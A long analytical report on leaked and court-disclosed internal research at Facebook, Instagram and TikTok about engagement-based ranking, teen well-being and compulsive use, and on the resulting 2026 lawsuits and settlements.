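It was harder to change how Facebook treated reshares. In April 2019 a data scientist proposed reducing the spread of "deep reshares", posts that reach people who are neither friends nor followers of the original author. Staff then tried removing downstream MSI for political and health posts. Less false content appeared in early tests, and Facebook adopted the change for those subjects in the spring of 2020.

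Anna Stepanov, who led the team, asked Zuckerberg to extend the change to other subjects. In her April 2020 notes on the meeting, she wrote that he was open to testing it but that "we wouldn't launch if there was a material tradeoff with MSI impact". This is among the clearest evidence in the collection of how Facebook weighed the two goals, but it is one employee's summary of one meeting. The published accounts don't show how much the wider change would have reduced MSI.

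Facebook did go further in places where it feared violence. Facebook's *Big Levers Ranking Experiment*, an undated internal post, sets out a one-month test on 4% of users in most of the countries it considered most at risk, leaving out the United States. Three groups would each get a different change:

- The system would slow down posts that were moving quickly along a chain of reshares.
- It would push down posts that had been through two or more reshares.
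- It would drop downstream MSI for every subject.

The three groups would together make up 3% of users, and the remaining 1% would be the comparison group. None of the three changes requires software to judge what a post says. Staff thought this made the changes easier to defend, and more useful in countries where Facebook had few fact-checkers and its classifiers missed a lot. The post doesn't give results, but an employee commented underneath that Facebook had already launched limits on deep reshares in Sri Lanka and Ethiopia and found them effective against inflammatory content.

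An experiment during the 2020 US election later supported the basic idea. When all reshares were removed, people saw less political news and less content from untrustworthy sources, but they also clicked and reacted less, according to CSMaP's *First Four Papers from US 2020 Facebook & Instagram Research Election Study*.

### Posts that users called "bad for the world"

A leak ten months before the Journal's series had exposed a similar trade-off. In *Facebook Struggles to Balance Civility and Growth*, Roose, Isaac and Frenkel (2020) described experiments that Facebook staff called "P(Bad for the World)". The company had asked users whether posts they had seen were good or bad for the world. Users were more likely to answer "bad" for posts that reached many people.

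Staff trained a model to predict that answer and used it to rank such posts lower. Users saw fewer objectionable posts, but they opened Facebook less often. "The results were good except that it led to a decrease in sessions," the team wrote in its summary. The team then tried a weaker penalty on a larger set of posts. That version left more objectionable posts in people's feeds but didn't reduce sessions or time spent, and Facebook approved it.

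In Ana's case, the ranking formula couldn't determine how much weight to give a survey-based prediction. Here the team had two settings to compare, and it chose the one that kept sessions steady. Joe Osborne, a Facebook spokesman, told the New York Times that the company never decides on a feed change solely because of its effect on time spent. That may be true, and sessions are a different measure from time spent. A fall in sessions also doesn't prove that users were worse or better off, since people who open an app less often may have found it duller or may have lost a reason to keep checking on an argument.

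Facebook also had other reasons to limit or reject changes, some of which might have failed even if the company had not cared about engagement. It built a tool to push down "hate bait", posts that break no rules but attract hateful comments, and used it only on groups. According to two people who knew of the discussions, the policy team had found that using it on pages would mostly affect right-wing publishers. Guy Rosen, the executive in charge, disputed this and said that the tool could unfairly penalize publishers for what their followers wrote. *Facebook Killed News Feed Fixes Over Fear of Conservative Backlash*, by Cameron, Wodinsky and DeGeurin, describes an August 2019 post in which an employee explained that Facebook had dropped an update favoring high-quality news because it expected accusations of anti-conservative bias.

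After the November 2020 election, Facebook temporarily gave more weight to its own scores for the quality of news publishers. This made mainstream outlets more visible and highly partisan pages less visible. Employees asked whether the "nicer news feed" could stay, and Rosen said the company had never planned to make it permanent.

### Turning the ranking off

The obvious way to try to avoid the damage from ranking by engagement is to stop ranking, and Facebook tested this in February 2018. A researcher switched off ranking almost completely for 0.05% of users, or roughly a million people. *Facebook Removed The News Feed Algorithm In An Experiment* (Kantrowitz, 2021) reported the results from the leaked documents.

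With the ranking algorithm off, engagement fell significantly, and people hid 50% more posts. They saw more posts from groups and twice as many from public pages they didn't follow, often because a friend had commented there. They spent longer scrolling and saw more advertisements, so Facebook made more money. Techdirt's *When Facebook Turned Off Its News Feed Algorithm* (2021) takes this as evidence against the ideas that ranking is the problem and that Facebook always does whatever makes it the most money.

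The test shows that ranking was useful, at least if hiding a post means that someone didn't want it. Comments and likes fell while scrolling and revenue rose, though these measures usually rise together. The researcher suggested that people were scrolling more to find something worth reading. Another possibility was that a dull feed gave them fewer reasons to click away to other parts of Facebook. The extra revenue might not have lasted if frustrated users eventually left.

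But the test compared a ranked feed with almost no ranking, and critics of MSI could reasonably want a feed ranked in some other way. The people in the test had also built up their lists of friends and pages while ranking was on. In a May 2018 presentation called "Is Ranking Good?", an employee argued that with ranking, adding a friend you don't care about has little downside, because you will rarely see that person's posts. Removing the ranking brings all those posts back. Someone who had picked their friends and pages for an unranked feed might have found it much more pleasant. The employee nonetheless described the evidence for ranking as "extensive, and nearly universal", and colleagues replied in the comments to dispute the criticisms.

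In a smaller design test, a researcher turned off video autoplay in the feed, hoping that people would write more posts of their own. The researcher thought that turning it off everywhere might be good for users' well-being in the abstract, but would be "difficult" because MSI and longer sessions would suffer at once.

### Carol Smith

In 2019 Facebook's researchers also created fake users to see where its recommendations led. "Carol Smith" was a conservative American, "Karen Jones" was a liberal one, and the third was a user in India. All three engaged only with what Facebook recommended.

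Carol's recommendations led to QAnon, a conspiracy theory about a secret ring of child abusers, within days of her joining (two days, according to The Markup). Karen began to see memes about "Moscow Mitch", critics' nickname for the Republican senator Mitch McConnell. The Indian account's feed filled with violent images connected to border clashes with Pakistan, and the researcher running it wrote that they had seen more pictures of dead people in three weeks than in their whole life.

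These accounts show that Facebook's software could lead a new user to extreme material they hadn't searched for. They can't show how many real people took that route, because each was a single account and few people accept everything an app recommends. The researchers also had no matching account with a different kind of feed, so they couldn't tell how much of the result came from ranking by engagement and how much from the groups and pages available to recommend. Outsiders have since run larger tests of this kind. Facebook called the Carol project "a perfect example" of research that improves its systems, and said it helped inform the decision to remove QAnon from the platform.

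### Facebook's defense

Facebook's most specific reply was that MSI had reduced the time people spent on the platform. In an October 2021 note quoted by ABC News (2021), Zuckerberg wrote that the company had made the change knowing it would do this. A business that only wanted to hold people's attention would probably not have chosen to show them fewer viral videos.

The documents partly support him. Hagey and Horwitz report that time on the platform did fall, as Facebook had predicted. But Metz cites an internal note from November 2019 that lists time spent looking at the News Feed among the things MSI had increased during 2018. Both could be right, because the feed is only one part of Facebook and the figures may cover different periods. Either way, the defense applies to the charge that Facebook maximized time, not to the complaint about comments and reshares, which the change was supposed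 to increase.

Facebook also argued that ranking is not the source of the world's divisions, since some partisan divisions in the United States had been growing for decades before Facebook existed. Zuckerberg, in *Mark Zuckerberg's full response re FB whistleblower testimony*, added that polarization was flat or falling in many other countries where people use social media just as heavily. This is a good argument against the claim that social media is enough to polarize a country. It is weaker against the Polish party's complaint, because a feed can reward nasty posts without changing how divided voters are overall, and Facebook's researchers were mostly writing about the posts.

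Facebook's broadest objection was that "a curated selection out of millions of documents" could not support fair conclusions about the company, according to a statement quoted in Fortune (2021). Another spokesperson noted that Haugen had worked there for less than two years and had never attended a decision meeting with top executives, according to the Columbia Journalism Review. Nick Clegg, Facebook's head of global affairs, accepted that the subjects were serious and that people could rightly hold the company to account for them, but in *What the Wall Street Journal Got Wrong* (2021) he accused the newspaper of "deliberate mischaracterizations" and of inventing bad motives.

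The objection about selection applies to only some claims. One genuine memo is enough to prove that an employee warned about reshares in April 2019. But even many such memos wouldn't show how often managers listened, because Haugen may not have copied the ones about problems that the company quietly fixed. Journalists then chose from what she had copied, and they had good reason to prefer rejected warnings to accepted ones.

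Some signs suggest that the selection wasn't wildly misleading. The collection includes results that help Facebook, such as those for the unranked feed. The Times had described the trade-off over "bad for the world" posts from separate sources before Haugen came forward. Brian Boland, a former executive who spent more than a decade at the company, told CBS News that the documents matched his experience, although he wasn't neutral, having quit over similar concerns. Facebook also had the other documents and could have published the missing context.

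Randomized tests are less vulnerable to this problem than memos, because a fair comparison between two groups remains fair whatever else is in the archive. But a company that runs thousands of tests will get some odd results by chance, and outsiders can't see whether anyone repeated a test and got a different result. Often they can't see the size of the effect either. The Times quoted a summary of the "bad for the world" test with no figure for the drop in sessions, so readers can't tell whether Facebook was unwilling to lose a tenth of its visits or a thousandth.

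The tests also measured what people saw, hid, clicked on or called bad for the world. The ranking tests that journalists described did not measure users' mood or health, which Facebook and Instagram studied separately.

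## The companies' own studies of how users fared

Meta's researchers surveyed users about their moods and body image, matched some of the answers to records of what people had seen, and ran a few experiments. Outsiders know about most of this work because Haugen copied it or lawyers suing the company obtained it. In January 2026 researchers at New York University's Stern School of Business put 31 of the studies into an online catalogue, which After Babel's *Mountains of Evidence* introduced to readers. The lawsuits have revealed less about TikTok, Snapchat and YouTube.

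Haidt and Rausch, who helped write the catalogue, had already taken a side. Their paper *Social media is harming adolescents* (2026) calls the evidence of harm "overwhelming" and counts corporate documents as one of seven kinds. Other researchers disagree. Platformer's *What a big study of teens says about social media* cites a 2019 study of more than 350,000 adolescents, in which digital technology use explained just 0.4% of the variation in well-being. Platformer also points out that the two sides are often answering different questions. An app could badly hurt a small minority of teenagers without visibly changing the average.

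The catalogue, like Haugen's collection, is a selection, and plaintiffs have little reason to publicize reassuring studies, so it can't show how often Meta's research found harm. A senior Meta data analyst told a Tennessee jury that such research should stay inside the company because the 2021 leak had shown that it would be "misinterpreted and misrepresented", according to Law360's *Meta Should Keep Research Internal, Data Whiz Tells Jury*. But keeping it internal also hides any results that would help Meta.

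Much of the detail comes from *Plaintiffs' Omnibus Opposition to Defendants' Motions for Summary Judgment* (2025), a brief that US school districts suing the companies filed in November 2025. It quotes Meta's documents in short fragments, and the documents weren't public at the time, according to Insurance Journal's *Meta Buried 'Causal' Evidence of Social Media Harm, Court Filings Allege* (2025). Meta's spokesman, Andy Stone, said the allegations relied on "cherry-picked quotes and misinformed opinions". In one fragment, a researcher tells colleagues that "IG is a drug", but she said in her deposition that she was being sarcastic, according to Briefly's *Meta allegedly buried internal research on social media harms*.

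Even a sound study may provide little evidence about ranking. Someone might feel worse after using Instagram because of the posts its software chose, a stranger's private message, or staying up until two in the morning. Only the first is direct evidence about optimizing for engagement, and few of the studies isolate it.

### Surveys of bad experiences

In 2021 Instagram asked 237,923 users whether they had come across any of 22 kinds of harm in the previous seven days. Staff called the survey the Bad Experiences and Encounters Framework. Arturo Béjar, a former Facebook engineering director, had returned in 2019 as a consultant to Instagram's well-being team and later made the findings widely known.

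The Wall Street Journal reported some of the results in 2023. In a single week, 26% of users under 16 had seen hostility towards someone because of their race, religion or identity, more than a fifth had felt worse about themselves after looking at other people's posts, and 13% had received unwanted sexual advances.

The Journal also reported that surveyed users were about 100 times more likely to say they had witnessed bullying than Meta's own statistics implied. At least part of that gap comes from what each figure counts. Meta's statistics gave the share of views that were of posts breaking its rules, while the survey counted people who had seen any bullying. If one view in 2,000 were of a bullying post, someone who saw 300 posts a day would see one about once a week. Users also count cruel remarks as bullying even when they break no rule. Meta's low number could therefore be accurate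 and still be a poor guide for parents to how likely their children were to see bullying.

Béjar sent his concerns to Zuckerberg and other executives in October 2021 and testified to the Senate two years later. In August 2026 he was a leading witness at a trial in Oakland, where he said that Meta's culture put user numbers ahead of protecting children (Ruwitch, 2026, *Whistleblower Arturo Béjar leads testimony in landmark trial against Meta*).

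The survey had no comparison group, so it can't show how many of these harms the same teenagers would have experienced on another app or at school. It also groups together harms that have different causes. Unwanted advances, for example, often arrive by private message, so changing how the feed is ranked might do nothing to stop them.

Recommendations can still play a part in unwanted contact. According to the districts' brief, a 2022 internal audit found that Instagram's tool for suggesting accounts to follow had recommended 1.4 million accounts of potential offenders to teenagers in a single day. That tool is a recommender system, but it is separate from the feed, so changing how the feed weighs comments or viewing time wouldn't fix it. The survey item closest to feed ranking is the one about feeling worse after seeing other people's posts, but the answers don't show whether the software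 chose those posts or the user looked for them.

Instagram surveyed 30,000 users in both May and October 2019, asking similar questions about 18 problems. Teenagers reported significantly more negative experiences than adults on 11 of them. The results help identify whom to protect, but they don't separate the app's effect from the ordinary troubles of being a teenager.

### "One in three teen girls"

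The best-known finding from the Haugen documents appears on an Instagram slide, which says that the company makes body image issues worse for one in three teen girls. The districts' brief traces this finding to a survey of 22,410 users. In a more careful version of the finding, from another internal presentation, 32% of teen girls reported that Instagram worsened bad feelings they already had about their bodies.

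The 32% is a percentage of the girls who had felt bad about their bodies, not of all girls. If half of teen girls had felt that way, the finding would apply to 16% of all teen girls.

In a September 2021 post, Facebook said that most of the girls who had struggled with body image reported that Instagram either helped or made no difference. The slide also covered 11 other problems, including loneliness, anxiety and sadness. For each of these, girls who had struggled with the problem were more likely to say that Instagram made it better than that it made it worse. Newspaper readers had mostly not heard about those results.

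The company was right that the figure covered only girls who already disliked their bodies, and the slide's headline was misleading. But a company should worry most about these girls, and about a third of them said the product made things worse.

Facebook also released copies of the presentations with annotations that played down the researchers' conclusions. The researchers were furious. One wrote that the company was "throwing us under the bus and making us sound incompetent". Another accepted that Facebook had to dispute the causal claim in public but asked why it was "so hard to take responsibility" internally for users' bad experiences.

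The same care is needed with a survey of 2,503 teenagers aged 13 to 17, whom the researchers tried to choose as a representative sample. One in five said that Instagram made them feel worse about themselves. The survey also asked teenagers who had particular feelings whether those feelings had started on Instagram:

| Feeling | Share of teens with that feeling who said it started on Instagram |
|---|---|
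| Not attractive | 41% |
| Having to create a perfect image | 39% |
| Not good enough | 24% |
| Alone or lonely | 21% |
| Down, sad or depressed | 10% |
| Wanting to hurt themselves | 9% |
| Wanting to kill themselves | 6% |

The 6% is a share of teenagers who had felt suicidal, not of all teenagers. People are also unreliable judges of what started a feeling, so the figure could be too high or too low. A girl might blame Instagram for a feeling that began at school, or fail to notice how much the app had changed what she considered normal.

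Still, the rows show that teenagers blamed Instagram far more often for worries about appearance than for depression, which suggests they weren't simply blaming an app they disliked for everything. The pattern fits an app built around photographs. It doesn't show that ranking in particular was to blame, because a girl can compare herself with her classmates just as easily in a feed sorted by date.

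### What unhappy teenagers saw

Meta could match a person's survey answers to the posts on their screen, which outside researchers usually can't do. One study combined a survey of 100,000 people with records of their behavior and found that about one in ten often or always experienced negative social comparison on Instagram, meaning they compared themselves with others and felt worse. In a survey of more than 50,000 users, 48% of teen girls said they often or always compared their appearance with other people's on the app. Researchers also found that people who saw more posts with at least 1,000 likes tended to feel worse.

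One team then trained a classifier, a model that sorts posts into categories, to find posts likely to make people feel bad about their looks. The team examined Explore, the part of Instagram that suggests posts from accounts a user doesn't follow. For 10% of teenagers, posts the classifier flagged made up 57% of the recommendations there, and the numbers were higher for girls.

This is closer to evidence about ranking than the surveys are, because Instagram's software chooses what appears in Explore. But the figure describes only a minority of teenagers, and the districts' brief doesn't give the share that a different ranking would have shown them. Those teenagers may already have been following fashion or fitness accounts.

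The team hoped that Instagram would use the classifier to recommend fewer of these posts to teenagers at risk. According to a former employee's testimony, Adam Mosseri, by then the head of Instagram, didn't approve the project, and the data scientist and data engineer who had worked on it left. The brief doesn't give his reasons. The plan would have directly tested whether changing the recommendations helped struggling teenagers.

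Reuters reported in October 2025 on a later study in which Meta surveyed 1,149 teenagers during the 2023–24 school year about how often they felt bad about their bodies after using Instagram. Researchers then reviewed samples of the posts those teenagers had seen over three months. For the 223 who often felt bad about their bodies, 10.5% of the posts were focused on bodies or close to eating-disorder material, compared with 3.3% for the others.

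Meta's researchers cautioned that they couldn't establish the direction of causation, since unhappy teenagers might have been seeking out this material. Even if they were, the ranking could still have contributed, because a system trained on engagement shows users more posts like the ones they linger on. One Meta document in the districts' brief describes how someone who is already feeling low responds to an upsetting post, and soon their Instagram is "flooded with it".

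The same gap could therefore appear in at least two situations. In one, a girl already dislikes her body, looks up diet videos and gets more of them, but they don't make her feel worse. In the other, each batch of videos makes her feel worse and watch more. Comparing how much teenagers saw doesn't show which one occurred. To find out, Meta would have had to reduce such posts for a random half of the unhappy teenagers and survey everyone again.

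Other documents in the brief deal more directly with ranking, but they measure teenagers' exposure to harmful material rather than how they felt. According to an internal slide, bullying, self-harm and violent material was more than twice as prevalent for teenagers as for the average user. An employee wrote that "optimizing for sessions just naturally distributes more harm to teenagers".

One technical document allowed a ranking change to worsen a safety measure by up to 0.24% for teenagers but only 0.1% for the general population. The districts present this as a decision to protect teenagers less, and an expert Meta had hired conceded that this was a plausible reading. The looser limit might also have been partly statistical, because a smaller group gives noisier results. Either way, a change that worsened the measure by 0.2% for teenagers could have passed.

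### Project Daisy

In 2019 Instagram began testing a version of the app that hid the number of likes on other people's posts. Users could still see the count on their own posts. The company hoped people would feel less pressure when posting and compare themselves with others less. Staff called the work Project Daisy and also tested the change on Facebook, but only in Australia.

The test results in Haugen's documents include the commercial cost, with a margin of error for each estimate:

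| Measure | Instagram | Facebook |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue | −1.0% (±0.9) | −0.23% (±2.29) |
| Advertisements shown in the feed | −0.06% (±0.19) | −0.29% (±0.27) |
| Clicks on advertisements | −0.92% (±0.30) | −0.43% (±0.31) |
| Clicks per advertisement shown in the feed | −0.61% (±0.32) | −0.20% (±0.27) |

Instagram's revenue loss could have been anywhere from 0.1% to 1.9%, or $10 million to $190 million for every $10 billion of annual revenue. The estimate for Facebook is too imprecise to show whether its revenue fell. Time spent on Instagram fell by 0.29%, according to the districts' brief.

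It is less clear how much users benefited. The brief quotes research in which hiding likes made people "significantly less likely to feel worse about themselves" and led both teenagers and adults to compare like counts less often. The brief doesn't give the size of either effect, and in a very large test, even a tiny improvement can be statistically significant. The New York Times, which saw internal documents in 2021, reported that the change hadn't relieved teenagers' social anxieties and that young people hadn't shared more photographs.

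Both accounts can be true, because someone may stop worrying about like counts without becoming less socially anxious in general. She may still worry about her body or her popularity. But the districts' brief alone makes the evidence for Daisy look stronger than it was. Instagram's researchers tentatively recommended the launch while admitting that their findings didn't strongly support it. Some users also missed the like counts, which had helped them find popular posts.

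Instagram planned to launch Daisy, which hid like counts, in March 2020 but held it back. Zuckerberg wrote that there was "something nice about not quantifying" likes but remained unconvinced about a full rollout. An internal message described Daisy as "pretty negative to FB metrics". On Facebook, teenagers had reported similar benefits, but they were only about 5% of users, and older users mostly hadn't worried about likes. Facebook's researchers advised against launching it there.

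Instagram finally released Daisy in May 2021 as an opt-in setting, explaining that some users had found hidden likes helpful and others annoying. Only 3.48% of young Instagram users turned it on between January 2023 and March 2025. Meta's own researchers had found that most people never change their default settings, so the low figure may not mean that few of them wanted it. A safety employee complained that the bar for improvements to well-being was "too high to be achievable".

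Daisy hid the like counts under posts but left the ranking formula alone, so any harm it reduced came from displaying likes, and it is only indirectly relevant to engagement optimization. The company had measured that the change reduced revenue and time spent, and had some evidence that it benefited users. It chose not to make the change the default.

### Compulsive use

Meta also studied people who felt unable to control how much they used its apps. It defined use as "problematic" if people very often or always felt guilt or a lack of control, and if their use affected their sleep, parenting, relationships or productivity just as often. In 2018 its researchers combined a survey of 20,000 American Facebook users with a month of records. They classed 3.1% as having severe problems and another 55% as having mild ones.

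Facebook published 3.1% as an "upper bound" on problematic use in the United States. The districts call that claim false because the figure left out mild cases. The figure is defensible if only severe cases count, but calling it an upper bound was risky because the result depended so much on the researchers' threshold for problematic use.

The following year, they revised the questions to match standard mental health surveys and put them to 42,000 people in several countries. This time 12.5% had problematic use, four times the earlier estimate, but the two figures can't be compared directly because both the questions and the countries had changed. According to the brief, Meta never published the second estimate.

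Interviews with 24 Facebook users who reported these problems suggested several triggers, including notifications and autoplaying videos. Researchers also listed the "mystery of the algorithm" as a trigger, because people kept checking Facebook when they weren't sure whether they would see their friends' posts or be able to find a post again. Ranking may therefore contribute to compulsive use, but 24 interviews can't show how much compulsive use would remain if Facebook kept the ranking and switched off autoplay and notifications.

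In 2023 Meta began following 4,000 American teenagers through a school year. In early results, 37% said they often used Instagram without paying attention to how much, and 28% had trouble controlling their use. Neither parental supervision nor family income was associated with how attentive they were to their use. This weakens an explanation companies might prefer, that lax parents are mainly to blame, but it doesn't identify which part of the app was responsible.

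### Project Mercury

Asking heavy users how they feel can't easily show whether the app made them unhappy or whether unhappy people use it more. In late 2019 Meta designed an experiment, called Project Mercury, to find out. It planned to ask a random group to stop using Facebook and Instagram for a month, while a comparison group kept using them as normal. The survey company Nielsen would help collect the answers, and researchers would add data from the apps and participants' phones. Staff thought the design was "much higher quality" than outside research.

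Meta first ran a pilot in which people who stopped using Facebook for a week reported less depression, anxiety, loneliness and social comparison. The districts' brief doesn't give the size of the improvements or the number of participants. Meta then halted the project and argued internally that "the existing media narrative around the company" had influenced the answers.

Stone has since said that the method was flawed. According to Fast Company, he described the problem as "expectation effects", meaning that people's beliefs about what will happen influence what they report, and suggested that the company was disappointed by its failure to overcome them, not by the findings. Participants who have read that Facebook is bad for them may say they feel better after quitting even if nothing has changed. Researchers running a drug trial can give the comparison group a dummy pill so that nobody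 knows who got the drug, but people in a Facebook study know whether they have quit. Random assignment doesn't solve this, because only the people who quit have a reason to expect an improvement.

Facebook's own researchers have found that users' beliefs about the platform are related to how they fare. In *Mindsets Matter*, Ernala, Burke and colleagues surveyed 29,284 people in 15 countries and matched their answers to Facebook's records. Among people who thought Facebook was good for them and for society, time on the platform had no significant association with well-being. This is one of the more favorable findings for the company, which published the work openly. However, the study wasn't an experiment, and people might think badly of Facebook because it has made them unhappy.

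The objection is reasonable, but it doesn't explain why Meta ended the research. Meta could have asked participants beforehand what they thought of Facebook and checked whether only its critics felt better after quitting. The full study would also have lasted four times as long and included phone data, which might have shown changes without relying on what people said. Allcott, Gentzkow and colleagues (2025) later found a small improvement in emotional state among people who left Facebook for six weeks before the 2020 election, though they too knew that they had quit.

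Some employees objected at the time. Nick Clegg asked whether media coverage could explain the whole effect. One researcher wrote that the study "does show causal impact on social comparison". Another worried that if the results leaked, Meta would look like the tobacco companies that knew cigarettes were harmful and did not disclose it.

In December 2020 senators asked Facebook whether it could determine if greater use by teenage girls had any correlation with signs of depression. It answered "No". The districts call this a lie and cite the pilot, but the brief doesn't say that the pilot included teenage girls, which weakens it as proof. The company's surveys are harder to reconcile with the answer, because the senators had asked only about a correlation and Facebook had been matching survey answers to records of use since at least 2018.

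Mercury could not have shown whether ranking was to blame, because people who quit Facebook give up everything else in the app along with the ranked feed. Meta would have needed a third group that stayed on Facebook with a differently ranked feed and answered the same questions about mood. It already had the means to do this, since it routinely changed the ranking for random groups of users and had a questionnaire ready.

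## Documents forced out by lawsuits

Meta kept its Project Mercury pilot private for about five years. The public learned of it in November 2025 from a court filing by school districts that had sued the company. A court can order a company to hand over documents, which journalists and academics can't do. But the process is slow, and at almost every stage the company can ask a judge to keep the documents secret.

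### How internal documents reach the public

Discovery is the stage of a US lawsuit in which each side must hand over relevant internal documents. It often begins only after a judge has refused to dismiss the case. State attorneys general can demand documents earlier, while they are still deciding whether to sue.

A protective order usually lets the other side's lawyers read documents handed over in discovery but not publish them. Parts of the documents can become public when lawyers quote them in court filings, which the public generally has a right to see. But a company can ask the judge to seal a filing or black out passages.

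The school districts filed their brief because the companies had asked for summary judgment, a ruling that there isn't enough evidence to justify a trial. To get to trial, the districts had to show the judge evidence that a jury could reasonably believe, so they quoted the most damaging fragments they had. That is why so much came out at once with so little context. At a trial, by contrast, lawyers show documents in open court and question the people who wrote them.

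Discovery has some advantages over a leak. Haugen copied what she could find, while lawyers can demand documents by subject and question their authors under oath. Under such questioning, the researcher who wrote "IG is a drug" said she was being sarcastic. Lawyers can also seek viewing records, which can show whether an executive opened an employee's warning. In August 2026 a magistrate judge ordered Meta to hand over records of who had worked on and viewed dozens of trial exhibits, according to Law360's *Meta Must Produce Collaborator Metadata In Addiction Suits*.

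### TikTok's failed redactions

In October 2024, some of TikTok's internal findings became public by accident. Fourteen attorneys general had sued the company after investigating it for more than two years. They had signed confidentiality agreements, so they blacked out TikTok's internal material in their complaints, but in Kentucky's complaint the text was still there under the black bars. Kentucky Public Radio copied and pasted it, revealing about 30 pages of secret material, as Allyn, Goodman and Kerr (2024) reported in *States probed TikTok for years*. A judge sealed the whole complaint the day after it was filed, at the state's request, but a local news site still had it the following Monday, according to MediaPost's *Kentucky AG Leaks TikTok Data About Metrics, Teen Addiction*.

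The most quoted claim in the Kentucky Attorney General's *Complaint* (2024) is that an average user "is likely to become addicted" to TikTok in under 35 minutes. The state got this figure by multiplying 260 videos by eight seconds each. The 260 comes from TikTok, but Kentucky added the description of it as addiction. TikTok called it the "habit moment" and counted videos watched during a user's first week, according to ABC News' *TikTok was aware of risks kids and teens face on its platform*. If the videos lasted 30 seconds each, they would take more than two hours to watch, or about 19 minutes a day for a week.

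TikTok used the figure of 260 videos in presentations about keeping users, so it probably marks the point after which new users tended to stay. People who watch that many in their first week may be those who liked the app from the start, so the figure doesn't show that watching 260 videos makes anyone dependent.

The documents about TikTok's screen-time tool are better evidence. In March 2023 the company introduced a 60-minute daily limit for minors, which they could easily bypass. In a test, teenagers' average use fell from 108.5 minutes a day to 107. According to the complaint, TikTok had three measures of success for the tool, and reducing screen time wasn't one of them. The first was "improving public trust in the TikTok platform via media coverage".

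According to the complaint, TikTok also planned to "revisit the design" of its time-limit tool if it reduced teenagers' use by more than 10%, or about 11 minutes a day. An executive approved the tool only on condition that it had minimal impact on the company's "core metrics". If so, TikTok had decided in advance to limit how effective the tool could be. Facebook had made a similar choice with posts that users called bad for the world.

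Other passages concern compulsive use, which an internal group called TikTank reported was "rampant". According to TikTok's own research, compulsive use correlated with anxiety and with loss of memory and empathy, and it interfered with sleep and schoolwork. Another study found that daily users under 18 spent 106 minutes a day on the app, 25% more than adults.

Only a few of the passages are about ranking. One employee followed several accounts with names like "painhub" and "sadnotes", and reported that it took 20 minutes to fall into a "negative" filter bubble. This was a single test, like Facebook's Carol Smith account, and the employee had chosen to follow sad accounts. In 2022 TikTok investigated its live video service and found many underage users receiving virtual gifts in exchange for stripping. One official concluded that content with "the highest engagement may not be the content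 we want on our platform", which describes the problem with using engagement as a proxy more plainly than most company documents do.

TikTok's spokesman, Alex Haurek, said the complaint "cherry-picks misleading quotes" and takes outdated documents out of context. A Kentucky court has since refused to dismiss the case, according to State AG Report's *TikTok Can't Scroll Past Kentucky's Lawsuit*, so it may go to trial.

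### The 2026 trials

Individuals, school districts and governments have filed thousands of similar lawsuits, too many to try one by one. Courts therefore pick a few "bellwether" cases to show both sides how juries respond. The first major trials took place in 2026.

| Date | Case | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| March 24 | New Mexico against Meta | Jury verdict against Meta |
| March 25 | A young woman against Meta and Google, Los Angeles | $6 million verdict, which Meta has appealed |
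| August | Tennessee against Meta, Nashville | Settled during the trial |
| August 26 | Four states against Meta, Oakland | Settled during the trial |
| September | New Mexico against Meta, in a separate case | Jury found that Meta had lied willfully 26 times |
| November 2 | Young users against Meta and Snap, Los Angeles | Last defendant settled during jury selection |

Common Dreams' *'Earthquake for Big Tech'* (2026) reported the two March verdicts, which came a day apart. The Los Angeles plaintiff said she had become addicted to the companies' platforms as a child. In June the judge refused to overturn the verdict in her case, according to Law360's *Meta, YouTube Lose Bid To Void $6M Addiction Verdict*. Meta appealed in July. According to Associated Press' *Meta appeals landmark jury verdict that found it to blame* (2026), the company is challenging the finding that it designed its platforms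 to hook young users without concern for their well-being.

California, Colorado, Kentucky and New Jersey were the first of the 29 states that sued Meta in 2023 to go to trial, in Oakland, and Zuckerberg was expected to testify. The trial ended after little more than a week, when Meta agreed to pay up to $17.1 billion to 52 attorneys general from states, territories and the District of Columbia. Bansal and Hendrix (2026) report in *What's in Meta's Teen Social Media Settlement* that $12 billion is guaranteed and that the rest depends on Meta's rivals accepting similar limits on teenage users and comparable payments. The judge approved the deal the same day, according to Law360's *Meta Judge Quickly OKs $17B Deal Over Social Media Harms*. A separate agreement with Texas brings the total to about $18 billion.

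Meta will pay the settlement over a ten-year period. Even if it pays the full $17.1 billion, annual payments would average less than 1% of its 2025 revenue, based on figures in *Meta reaches $17 billion settlement with states in landmark trial* (Ortutay and Chan, 2026). The company admitted no wrongdoing. The deal also ended Tennessee's case but did not resolve claims by individuals and school districts.

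The only jury verdict since then came in September, when a New Mexico jury found that Meta had lied about subjects including data privacy, hate speech and misinformation, according to Law360's *Meta Lied About Data Privacy, New Mexico Jury Finds*. The second Los Angeles trial never opened. Meta settled on October 30, and Snap, the only remaining defendant, settled the following Monday, as Law360's *Snap Inks 11th Hour Deals Ending Social Media Harm Trial* reported. Because of the settlements, lawyers had no chance to show their documents to a jury in that trial.

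### What the courts decided

Of these results, the Los Angeles verdict comes closest to a finding that a platform hurt someone. To hold a company liable for negligence, jurors need only think it more likely than not that the company failed to take reasonable care and that this failure was a substantial cause of the plaintiff's injury. The Los Angeles jurors heard a great deal of evidence, and the judge overseeing the cases there had ruled in 2025, over the companies' objections, that experts could testify about harm.

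But the verdict is about one young woman and whole products, so it doesn't separate the effect of Instagram's ranking on her from the effects of notifications, autoplay or endless scrolling. Jurors also didn't find Zuckerberg credible, according to Law360's *How A Texas Pastor Beat Mark Zuckerberg In Landmark Trial*. That is a good reason to doubt his testimony, but it doesn't measure what a feed does to its users.

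Plaintiffs in American courts have a reason to avoid the subject of ranking. Section 230, a 1996 law, largely protects platforms from liability for what their users post, so lawyers concentrate on design features. They can more easily argue that endless scrolling has nothing to do with users' posts than make the same argument about ranking software, which chooses between those posts. In the second Los Angeles case, the plaintiffs' allegations included endless scrolling, according to CBS News' *Jury selection begins in Meta and Snap trial*.

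New Mexico's first case was mainly about deception, which depends on what a company told the public, not on how much harm it caused. A later phase of that case concerned public nuisance, an unreasonable interference with something the public shares, such as health or safety. A court can find a nuisance without determining how much of the damage the ranking formula caused.

The August settlement establishes nothing about the facts, because Meta may have expected to lose or may have been unwilling to take even a small risk. The company had said in a court filing that penalties could reach $1.4 trillion, a figure that legal experts called unlikely, if not impossible. If Meta had believed there was a 2% chance of paying that much, the expected cost would have been $28 billion, well above what it agreed to pay.

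### Sessions or time

The trials produced sworn testimony about what Meta was trying to increase. In Nashville, Instagram's data scientist testified that the target was sessions, not time, according to Law360. In Oakland, Béjar testified that Meta focused on both how often people used its products and how long they stayed. Both witnesses said Meta wanted more visits, but they disagreed about whether it also wanted more time.

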